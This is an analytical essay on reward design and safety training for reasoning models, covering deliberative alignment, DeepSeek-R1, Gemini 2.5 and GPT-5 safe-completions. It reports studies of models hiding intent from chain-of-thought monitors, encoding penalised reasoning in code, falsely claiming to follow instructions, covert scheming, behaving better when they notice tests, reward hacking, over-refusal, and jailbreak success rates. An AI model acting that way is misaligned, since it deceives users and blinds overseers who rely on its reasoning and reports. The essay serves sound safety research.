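OpenAI soon had experimental evidence for the worry. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that another language model could catch a reasoning model cheating on coding tasks by reading its chain of thought. When OpenAI penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. The company recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models, advice that Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* endorsed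 in much stronger terms. *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* (McCarthy et al., 2025) describes a model that was penalised for using particular strings in its chain of thought. The model replaced the strings with a code, still solved the task by the same method, and extended the code to similar strings that had never appeared in training.

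Hiding the reasoning also prevents the judge from telling whether a model is lying about how it reached its answer. Halstead and Westover asked models to factorise 6,340,427 by working through a short program exactly as written, and then to report whether they had skipped any steps. The number is 1861 × 3407, but the models usually took a shortcut and called it prime. A judge that sees only the answer can't check whether the model tried some 2,500 divisors, so a confident false claim to have followed every step may receive a higher reward than admitting the shortcut.

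They ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each. In their table, o1 falsely claimed to have followed the instructions in 123 of 150 runs, and o1-preview did so in 61 of 151. They would expect this result if the judge's reward had encouraged lying. The evidence is weak because o1 probably had other extra training too, and because the percentages in their text are much lower than those implied by their table. Still, the incentive they describe is real, and a better-written policy wouldn't remove it.

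Hiding the chain of thought from the judge does not fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways a reward on the answer alone can still change the reasoning. A model trained to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each. A companion post, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that these countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with no loss of task performance.

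*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) provides the best evidence against leaving the chain of thought entirely alone. The researchers trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to conceal product defects from customers. They also trained it on documents describing a monitor that read its reasoning and would have it shut down for concealment. The model learned to disguise its reasoning, although no reward had ever penalised that reasoning. The researchers then trained it for 700 more steps to make its chain of thought easier to monitor. On 200 new scenarios, the rate at which it denied a real defect fell from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent. The monitor caught 39.5 per cent of those lies before the extra training and 93.1 per cent afterwards.

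These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because punishing a model for incriminating thoughts encourages it to hide them, while training it to reason legibly doesn't. A judge that marks down any chain of thought in which the model considers breaking the policy would encourage such hiding, so OpenAI was probably right not to show its judge the reasoning. But o1's chain of thought was still under training pressure, since OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model on selected examples of reasoning about the rules.

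### Constitutional AI with reasoning added?

Astral Codex Ten describes deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought" and calls it a good but straightforward extension of existing technology. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also groups deliberative alignment with constitutional AI. OpenAI called deliberative alignment the first method to teach a model the text of its safety specification directly. The company argued that earlier methods used the specification only to produce training labels, so the model never learned what the rules were.

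The first stages of OpenAI's method and Constitutional AI are more alike than OpenAI acknowledges. In Constitutional AI, a helpful-only model also works from written principles, and Anthropic fine-tunes on the resulting full answers, not just labels, with the principles removed. But Anthropic kept only the revised answers and discarded the critiques that applied the principles. OpenAI kept the reasoning, including the rule citations, which allows o1 to bring up a policy when it gets a new request, whereas Anthropic's 2022 assistant answered straight away.

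The second stages differ more. Unlike Anthropic's preference model, OpenAI's judge receives the written rules with every answer it scores. Sparrow's rule model and GPT-4's rubric grader already worked this way before December 2024.

That leaves training a model on reasoning that cites the rules as OpenAI's own contribution. This is a narrower claim than the announcement makes, but an important one if the fine-tuning stage had as large an effect as the results suggest.

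Reciting rules may not be the best use of a model's reasoning. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) finds that long, legalistic rules can make a model apply them too rigidly, and that a few simple rules combined with worked cases produce more robust behaviour. Its method, which also uses reinforcement learning, made models less harmful and reduced over-refusal.

### Unsafe answers that survive the training

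Pathmanathan and Huang examined the unsafe behavior that remains after deliberative alignment. They had seven reasoning models write policy-based examples, then used these to train six smaller models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some of the smaller models further with GRPO, taking the reward from a guard model, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe.

Using a more capable teacher did not reliably make the student safer, but learning from a weak teacher reliably reduced the student's general ability. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge fell by about half after it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

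The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt that a student had answered unsafely, the student answered a large share of those prompts safely more often than not. The student's internal state was also closer to that of the original model, before any safety training, at the end of an unsafe answer than at the end of a safe one. So the training seems to have added a new way of responding without erasing the old one.

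Pathmanathan and Huang used this to select, from eight answers, the one least like the original model's. Selecting answers this way cut successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 per cent, depending on the benchmark, and by 22 to 48 per cent in models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. These reductions come from the selection method, not from deliberative alignment itself.

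The study is weaker evidence about o1 than its title suggests. OpenAI trained a strong reasoning model on examples the model had generated itself, whereas the study trained small models with no prior reasoning training on examples from other models. Unlike OpenAI's judge, the study's guard model also didn't read the policy that the examples were based on. The inconsistency still matters to anyone applying the recipe to a small open model, because an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again.

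### Rules against scheming

Mowshowitz's main objection was that deliberative alignment teaches a model to follow a rulebook, so it would prevent deception only where the rulebook forbids it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried including such a rule. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained versions of two later reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short specification against scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The specification's first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, share its reasoning with people, and refuse and report the problem if it can't comply.

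The researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, built separately from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

That is roughly a thirtyfold drop, but the models also became better at noticing tests after the anti-scheming training, as they did after ordinary reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited the chain of thought to remove the idea that this was an evaluation, and decreased when they inserted it. Some of the drop may therefore reflect good behaviour under observation. A later OpenAI post treats this as a general problem for behavioural tests of alignment.

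The same training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where a typical lie is claiming to have fixed some code. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing the two results directly. It also says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. The smaller reduction is probably the better guide to how such a model would treat its users.

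The researchers relied on the chain of thought to judge why the models had stopped scheming. After training, the models often quoted the anti-scheming rules before acting on them. This is encouraging, but deliberative alignment fine-tunes a model to produce such quotations, so a model that had only learned to cite the rules could write the same thing as one that had absorbed them.

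## DeepSeek-R1 and after: safety scores beside verifiable rewards

In January 2025, a month after OpenAI described deliberative alignment, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. R1 matched o1 at competition mathematics (79.8 per cent against 79.2 on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition), but DeepSeek used an older method to train it for safety. During reinforcement learning, fixed checks scored the mathematics and code, and two learned reward models scored everything else, with no grader reading a safety specification. An expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2026, describes both reward models and reports an unusually detailed set of safety tests.

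### One formula, several kinds of prompt

DeepSeek first trained a model on reasoning problems alone. It used that model to write most of the 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with a stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning problems with general requests. The reward in this last stage is

Reward = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

R_reasoning = R_rule

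R_general = R_reward model + R_format

R_rule is the sum of an accuracy reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a format reward, which encourages the model to put its chain of thought between two markers. R_language is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language, so 180 words out of 200 earn 0.9. DeepSeek added R_language because R1 tended to mix Chinese and English.

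Each answer is scored using only the terms in the formula that apply to its type of prompt, although the formula appears to score every answer for both correctness and safety. DeepSeek had assigned every general prompt to either a helpfulness set or a safety set.

| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Source of the main reward | Text it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic | 63,000 | Match with a reference answer | Final answer |
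| Code | 25,000 | Tests | The program |
| General, helpfulness set | 66,000 | Helpfulness reward model | Final answer |
| General, safety set | 12,000 | Safety reward model | Chain of thought and final answer |

R1 scored each of its two general prompt sets with only one reward model, either helpfulness or safety. Llama 2 also sorted its prompts, but its safety score replaced the helpfulness score on any prompt where the response's safety score fell below 0.15. R1 had no such check, so the safety model would probably never score an answer to a question about a blocked drain, even one that recommended mixing bleach and acid, because the question would probably be in the helpfulness set. The helpfulness model might still give that answer a low score for being wrong, but the criteria used to label its training data don't mention harm.

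A useful answer earns no extra reward on prompts in the safety set. A refusal would get a full score if DeepSeek's guidelines count it as safe, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't reprint the guidelines used for training. R1 refused very little in the tests reported below.

### A safety model trained on single answers

To train the safety reward model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines. The model learned from one answer at a time. DeepSeek doesn't print the loss, but the usual choice for such labels is

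penalty = −log σ(r) for a safe answer, and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an unsafe one

where r is the model's score. This is the Bradley–Terry penalty with a single score in place of the gap between two. (An appendix says instead that both reward models learned from ranked answers. The main text is more specific and gives a formula with a single answer in it, so it is probably right.)

As in Safe RLHF, the labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. But labels alone don't record how harmful a response is, so a tasteless joke and a recipe for nerve gas may get the same label. DeepSeek's safety model is essentially the plain classifier that had worked less well for Dai and colleagues, but DeepSeek used the model's score directly as a reward instead of subtracting it from a helpfulness score.

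GRPO makes the lack of gradation worse. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and four acceptable answers get 0.97, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.98, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.01, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Even on prompts the model already handles safely, it gets full-sized updates from score differences that are probably noise.

DeepSeek built the helpfulness model from comparisons, with its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 as the labeller:

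1. V3 received a question and two answers, and wrote its own answer first.
2. It compared the two with its own, looking for mistakes, relevance, concision and missing information, and gave one of five verdicts from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".
3. DeepSeek repeated this four times with the answers in random order, because language models tend to favour a position, and averaged the verdicts.
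4. It kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long ones.

This left 66,000 pairs. Constitutional AI had used an AI to judge harmlessness and people to judge helpfulness. DeepSeek used an AI to judge helpfulness, so AI judges had now been used for both.

#### Scoring the reasoning as well

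The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but the safety model also scores the chain of thought. OpenAI made the opposite choice for o1. Scoring the chain of thought risks teaching a model to hide harmful reasoning. But anyone who runs R1 can read its reasoning, and bomb instructions are as usable there as in the final answer.

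R1's results on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that also covers copyright, suggest that the worry about harmful reasoning was justified. Without any outside filter, R1 scored 58.0 per cent for safety when DeepSeek evaluated only the final answer, and 35.0 per cent when the evaluation included the chain of thought. So on roughly a quarter of the prompts, the final answer passed but the reasoning apparently did not, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 against unsafe reasoning.

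The gap may be specific to HarmBench. On two other public tests, XSTest and Do-Not-Answer, including the reasoning raised the score by about a point. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright, since R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request. A model that recites the lyrics in its reasoning and then refuses to give them in its answer would produce such a gap. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, found a milder version of the effect, with slightly more policy violations when the reasoning was visible.

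### Why the reward models came in last

The final stage ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, DeepSeek used only reasoning problems and fixed checks. It added general prompts and the learned reward models only for the last 400, because it had found that longer training with those models led to reward hacking.

In the training curves, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the language model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to the language model learning to exploit biases in the reward model. The Codeforces score is a good check for this because it comes from running programs, so appealing but incorrect answers don't raise it.

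DeepSeek reports no such curve for the safety model. The case for limiting the safety reward is therefore extrapolated from helpfulness, which is reasonable because both rewards come from learned models. If each step used 512 answers, as in the earlier stage, 400 steps would produce about 205,000 answers. Anthropic's 2022 assistant showed signs of exploiting its preference model after roughly 150,000. The comparison is loose because many of R1's answers were to mathematics problems, but 400 steps doesn't look excessively cautious.

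But this leaves only a short period of safety training. By comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sister model, for 10,400 steps on fixed checks alone. The longer a developer can safely train on mathematics, the greater this imbalance becomes.

The final stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Part of the ArenaHard gain may be circular, because DeepSeek labelled its helpfulness pairs with a prompt in ArenaHard's format. DeepSeek reports no such comparison for safety. Its results for four earlier stages of R1 cover 21 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, none of which tests safety, so nobody outside the company can tell what the safety reward achieved.

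### Safe with a filter, easy to break without one

DeepSeek's official service supplements R1's training with a filter. A program checks each user message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds one, DeepSeek-V3 receives the question, R1's answer and a prompt with eleven safety standards. V3 writes an analysis, then lists the numbers of any standards the answer breaks. The system uses this output to decide whether to retract the answer.

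The standards are quite specific. One treats unsafe content as a violation even if it comes with a disclaimer. Others forbid predicting an earthquake within the next six months, or promising to send an email that the assistant can't send. But one requires compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which leaves much open to interpretation.

This is effectively a rubric grader. DeepSeek could have used it to supply a reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but used it to screen conversations in its deployed service instead. V3 was probably accurate enough to supply a reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it a score of 87.0 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench, or 89.5 when six of its judgments are combined by vote, against 86.2 to 88.1 for three versions of GPT-4o.

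DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on its own set of 1,120 questions, which cover 28 kinds of risk in Chinese and English. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or refused, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95 per cent of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates. Each pair of columns in the table gives the percentages of unsafe and refused answers, and the remaining answers were safe.

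| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

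DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 without its filter is moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o, is fair for plain questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 30.4 per cent. DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well is true only with the filter. Without it, 28.9 per cent of R1's answers on crime were unsafe, the worst result of any model in the test.

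The comparison with other companies' models is a little unfair to R1, because their results include whatever filters those companies run. DeepSeek-V3 without its filter is a fairer comparison, since it was trained from the same base model. It gave unsafe answers to 36.4 per cent of the jailbreaks, less than half R1's rate. Any benefit from R1's safety reward didn't offset the other differences between the two models. Some of the gap in their rates may come from R1's reasoning, if GPT-4o evaluated that as well as the answer.

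The filter works by blocking answers, including some safe ones. Against jailbreaks, it cut unsafe answers from 85.9 to 4.3 per cent and safe answers from 12.2 to 8.4 per cent, while refusals rose from 1.9 to 87.3 per cent. On plain questions, it cut unsafe answers by nearly 17 percentage points and safe answers by about 5.

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages and gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. R1 got 74.2 per cent of the possible points without the filter and 85.9 per cent with it, compared with 88.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This scoring has the same problem as the toothache rubric, because a model that refused every question would get 80 per cent, more than R1 without the filter.

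R1 averaged 95.0 across six public benchmarks with the filter and 85.9 without it. The entire gap comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six for which DeepSeek reports separate scores with and without the filter. On the other five, R1 scored within a few points of most of its rivals. Those tests consist mainly of direct questions, which may be why R1's scores on them are such a poor guide to the jailbreak results.

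People who download R1's weights get the model without the filter. DeepSeek recommends that they build a similar filter and has published the prompt to help. The only protection included in the weights comes from training, so developers of open models have more reason than most to get the safety reward right.

### Rubrics take over the general prompts

By December 2025 DeepSeek had changed how it scored general requests. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reasoning, agent tasks (multi-step jobs that use tools) and "human alignment" now share a single stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still scores reasoning and agent tasks with fixed checks, a length penalty and the reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, it uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

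DeepSeek merged the stages to stop the model from forgetting one skill while it learned another. This also seems to have removed the tight limit on training with reward models. R1 trained with its learned reward models for 400 steps, whereas V3.2 trained on the whole mixture for thousands. Either DeepSeek trusts rubric graders to withstand much longer training, or it has found another way to limit reward hacking. Models do learn to exploit rubric graders, and DeepSeek hasn't published a curve like the one for R1 that would show which explanation is right.

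V3.2's version of GRPO also no longer divides by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, so the four acceptable answers with scores of 0.97 and 0.99 would now get advantages of only −0.01 and +0.01.

The DeepSeek-V3.2 report describes no safety reward and gives no safety results. Before the merged stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models to produce examples for writing, question answering and six other domains, from mathematics to web search, but safety was not one of them. A rubric for a medical question could easily include a criterion about overdoses, and the "human alignment" data may well include harmful requests, but the report mentions neither. Outsiders therefore know less about DeepSeek's safety reward for V3.2 than about its safety reward for R1.

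*MatrixReward* (2026), a paper from outside DeepSeek, used the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write three to five criteria for each of 2,560 questions, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models to grade answers against them. Its four benchmarks measure general chat and writing quality, so the results are not evidence about safety.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had combined the two kinds of reward a few months before V3.2. Its report *Kimi K2* (2025) pairs verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model judges its own output. Moonshot AI's launch post, also titled *Kimi K2*, gives mathematics and competition coding as examples of tasks with verifiable rewards, and writing a research report as an example of a task the model judges itself. *Born To Be Agentic*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the rewards for mathematics and code came from known solutions and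 unit tests rather than from K2's own judgment.

Self-grading is attractive because the grader improves as the model trains. But it is as circular as GPT-4's rubric grader was, and safety has no fixed check, like a unit test for code, that can correct the model's blind spots.

The risks have grown since then. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 completed 32 per cent of a benchmark for developing software exploits, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at such work as of June 2026. However, in 41 attempts K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which runs code of the attacker's choice.

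### Gemini 2.5 keeps the preference model and adds a critic

Google didn't choose between the two approaches. Its name for the method behind Gemini 2.5 is RL\*F, short for reinforcement learning from human *and critic* feedback, and the reward combines two scores:

- The *data reward model* is a learned reward model of the familiar kind, trained on people's preferences between answers.
- The *critic* is a grader with rubrics written in advance.

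*Gemini 2.5* reports that Google gathers prompts for both scorers from conversations between people and models, or between two models, and tries to cover all its safety policies. Those policies prohibit six kinds of content, including hate speech, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google also specifies that Gemini should refuse only if no helpful answer would stay within the policies, and that any refusal should be respectful and assume good intent. Training aims at both the prohibitions and this desired behavior, so the model isn't rewarded simply for saying less.

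Google notes that it can revise the critic's rubric without collecting new data, which is the usual advantage of a prompted grader. It also uses written principles earlier in training. When Gemini breaks a policy or refuses needlessly, Google revises the answer using recipes "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI" and some human help, then fine-tunes on the revised answer.

Having both scorers didn't remove the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Google acknowledges that Gemini 2.0 was much safer than 1.5 but refused a wide range of harmless requests, and that it trained 2.5 to refuse less. The table shows these changes in the smaller "Flash" models. The first two columns of numbers give changes from 1.5 Flash on Google's own development tests. The last two show how often automated attackers, which were also Gemini models, got a dangerous answer or an unhelpful one.

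| Model | Policy violations, English | Helpfulness | Dangerous answers under attack | Unhelpful answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | baseline | baseline | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | down 12.7% | down 13.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | down 8.2% | up 13.6% | 26.9% | 6.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a third of the reduction in violations that 2.0 had achieved, but became much more helpful. That trade-off seems worthwhile, particularly because Google's reviewers found that most of the newly flagged answers were either false alarms or not serious. The real violations were mostly sexual or hateful passages that users had explicitly requested in fiction. But violations on prompts with images rose by 6.4 per cent from 1.5 Flash.

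The attack figures come from prompts that attackers optimised to make the model fail, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. The figures also depend on prompted and fine-tuned Gemini models as judges, which may miss the same problems as a critic from the same family. Google's main safeguard is a separate team that tests each model before release on prompts the developers never see. That team also found lower violation rates for Gemini 2.5 than for earlier Gemini models on most kinds of input.

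These results can't show whether the critic or the human preferences contributed more, because Google changed the data, the algorithm and the amount of training at the same time and published no run with either scorer removed. Google also didn't publish the rubrics or the formula that combines the two scores. That formula determines the reward when the critic scores an answer low for safety but the data reward model scores it high.

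## GPT-5: multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI published the reward formula for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The formula multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the method, called safe-completion training. A safe-completion is an answer that helps as much as the safety specification allows. OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to either answer in full or refuse.

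### One question in two wordings

OpenAI asked o3, the reasoning model that GPT-5 replaced, for the same technical details in two ways. The details could help someone run a fireworks display or build an explosive device. The first request read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with figures and recommended components. The second sounded more like it came from someone who wanted to set something off, and o3 refused in one line. In its chain of thought, o3 treated the first request as a design calculation, but checked the second against the policy on weapons and concluded that it had to refuse.

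A full answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases. But o3 had learned to decide whether to help based on the request, and an attacker controls how the request is worded.

GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request was neutral. It explained why, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Most of this could help someone planning a licensed display but would be of very little use to a bomb-maker.

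The old choice between complying and refusing was especially awkward for *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications and are common in biology and cybersecurity. A detailed protocol may be harmful where a general explanation is not, but a model limited to those two options had to treat them alike. Developers therefore had to either block many students and researchers or accept that the model would reveal some dangerous details.

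### Two scores, multiplied

Safe-completion training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment. The model that writes the fine-tuning examples chooses between three kinds of response instead of two: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In one example, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and recommends saving up for the earbuds.

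The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, but not the chain of thought, and each gives a score between 0 and 1:

- *Safety, s,* measures how well the answer complies with the specification. Full compliance earns 1, a severe or definite violation earns 0, and a borderline, minor violation falls in between.
- *Helpfulness, h,* is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user indirectly, with useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

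The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into modern cars. The table gives invented scores for four answers. The last two columns show what happens if the safety grader scores the two flawed answers 0.3 too high.

| Answer | s | h | h × s | h + s | h × s, lenient grader | h + s, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for one model of car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
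| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| An account with some borderline detail | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| A general overview, with advice for owners | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With an accurate grader, the product puts the answers in the order OpenAI wants. The overview comes first and the instructions last, and the bare refusal earns very little. But adding the scores gives the same order. The two formulas would even train a model on these four answers in much the same way. With GRPO, the advantages from top to bottom would be −1.17, −0.76, +0.66 and +1.27 for the product and −1.15, −0.73, +0.52 and +1.36 for the sum. (OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm, so GRPO is only an illustration.)

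Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores works much better than adding them when every answer is unsafe. Suppose a jailbreak works and the model writes four answers with a safety score of 0. Two are vague, with a helpfulness score of 0.4, and two are detailed, with a helpfulness score of 0.9. If the scores are added, the detailed answers get a higher reward, so training makes the model more dangerous. If they are multiplied, all four answers get a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

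This protection works only if the safety scores are exactly zero. If the grader gives all four answers a safety score of 0.05, the products are 0.02 and 0.045, and ordinary GRPO reinforces the detailed answers because it magnifies small gaps between rewards.

Both formulas also fail when the grader is lenient on the car question. The account with borderline detail then earns the most, and the step-by-step instructions earn more than the bare refusal. The product fails slightly sooner than the sum, because the borderline account overtakes the overview once its safety score passes 0.67, compared with 0.7 for the sum. Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from compensating for a violation only if the grader recognises the violation.

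A grader that is too strict about safety teaches the model to give vague answers to harmless questions. A complete answer to such a question should score 1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 1. If the grader wrongly gives it 0.5 for safety, its reward falls to 0.5, and a vague answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns more. In refusal training, the same mistake led to refusals, which are easier to count than vague answers.

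The formula treats safety and helpfulness equally, so a completely safe but useless answer earns zero, as does a completely useful but unsafe one. Safety takes priority because of how the two scores are defined. A model can nearly always find something safe to offer, and h gives it credit for doing so. Unlike Safe RLHF, the formula has no separate weight on harm to adjust, but it still implies a tradeoff, since cutting either score by a tenth cuts the reward by a tenth. On a prompt that Meta hadn't tagged as risky, Llama 2's rule would have ignored the borderline account's safety score of 0.5, which is above the threshold, and given the account a reward of 0.9.

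### From the user's intent to the answer's effect

Rewarding safe partial help requires a specification of which partial help is safe. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. OpenAI considers this policy appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4, but too crude for models that can reason about a request.

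The test in the revised policy is whether the answer would *meaningfully facilitate* harm, meaning make a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, revealing sensitive data and suggesting ideas can all do this, but general information usually doesn't. The policy therefore allows a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not highly actionable help with stealing a car.

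Intent now matters only when the user clearly states a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then politely refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The same overview can therefore be safe in one conversation and a violation in another. An attacker still has a reason to hide a bad motive, but doing so should get them only the overview, whereas o3 supplied the details.

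The change also makes the reward less dependent on how OpenAI sorts its prompts. Each prompt still has a category, such as privacy or erotic content, but the category only determines which part of the specification applies. Prompts no longer come with a response type, as they did in Rule-Based Rewards.

The safety grader therefore has a much harder job than checking whether an answer is a refusal. It has to estimate how much a particular detail would help a criminal, which in some fields takes expert knowledge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reprints the prompts that OpenAI used to evaluate the finished models for intent, helpfulness and severity, but not the instructions for scoring s and h, and it reports no accuracy figures for either score. Accuracy matters because, in the worked example, an error of less than 0.2 in one safety score was enough to change the winner.

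### The controlled comparison

OpenAI compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. One pair was a controlled comparison, with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Its two models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data, so this comparison isolates the effect of the training method.

The test prompts came from about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT conversations on safety-related topics. Two thirds concerned illicit behaviour, including biological and cybersecurity risks, and the rest were about hate, erotic content and sensitive personal information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then did the grading in three steps:

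1. It read the prompt alone and classified the user's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious. It tended towards caution, so some of the "malicious" prompts are arguably dual-use.
2. It labelled each answer safe or unsafe under the policy for its category.
3. It scored the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by a small margin on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts.

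That last number is less impressive than it sounds. On OpenAI's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2, and concrete, appropriate alternatives 3, so a model that replaces one-line refusals with suggestions gains a point or two almost by definition. The result shows that training changed the form of the refusals, but not how many people with malicious requests wanted the suggestions. The gains on dual-use prompts are smaller but more impressive, because the model became both safer and more useful on them.

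The one regression was on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. This is probably because an explanation followed by alternatives can include harmful details, while a one-line refusal contains none. An improvement on hateful requests helped to hide the regression in the overall figure for malicious prompts.

OpenAI suggests that these extra failures were probably of low severity. It had a reasoning model rate the harmfulness of the unsafe answers, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. This grader did not have the safety policy, so it couldn't simply repeat the policy's judgements. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less often of moderate or high severity than the refusal-trained model's, and on malicious prompts the clearest change was a fall in high-severity answers.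 This supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because the ratings combine malicious prompts from every category.

OpenAI also tested both models on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Some would be dangerous to answer in full detail, and others only looked dangerous. The two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. That gain is worthwhile for a developer who would otherwise refuse most questions about virology.

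The two models differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their reward, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. OpenAI reports no run that instead added the two scores or put a threshold on safety, so the experiment can't show how much multiplying them contributed. For OpenAI's o1, most of the improvement on ordinary refusals seems to have come from fine-tuning, and the same could be true here.

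### o3 against GPT-5

The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. On the 9,000 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. It was also more helpful at every level of intent.

These models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the gains can't be attributed to safe-completion training alone. In the controlled pair, that training made almost no overall difference to safety on malicious prompts, so much of GPT-5's 10-point gain there probably came from something else. OpenAI's alternative explanation is that stronger models learn safe-completion better, which the data don't rule out. The dual-use gain is easier to attribute to the method, since both pairs show one.

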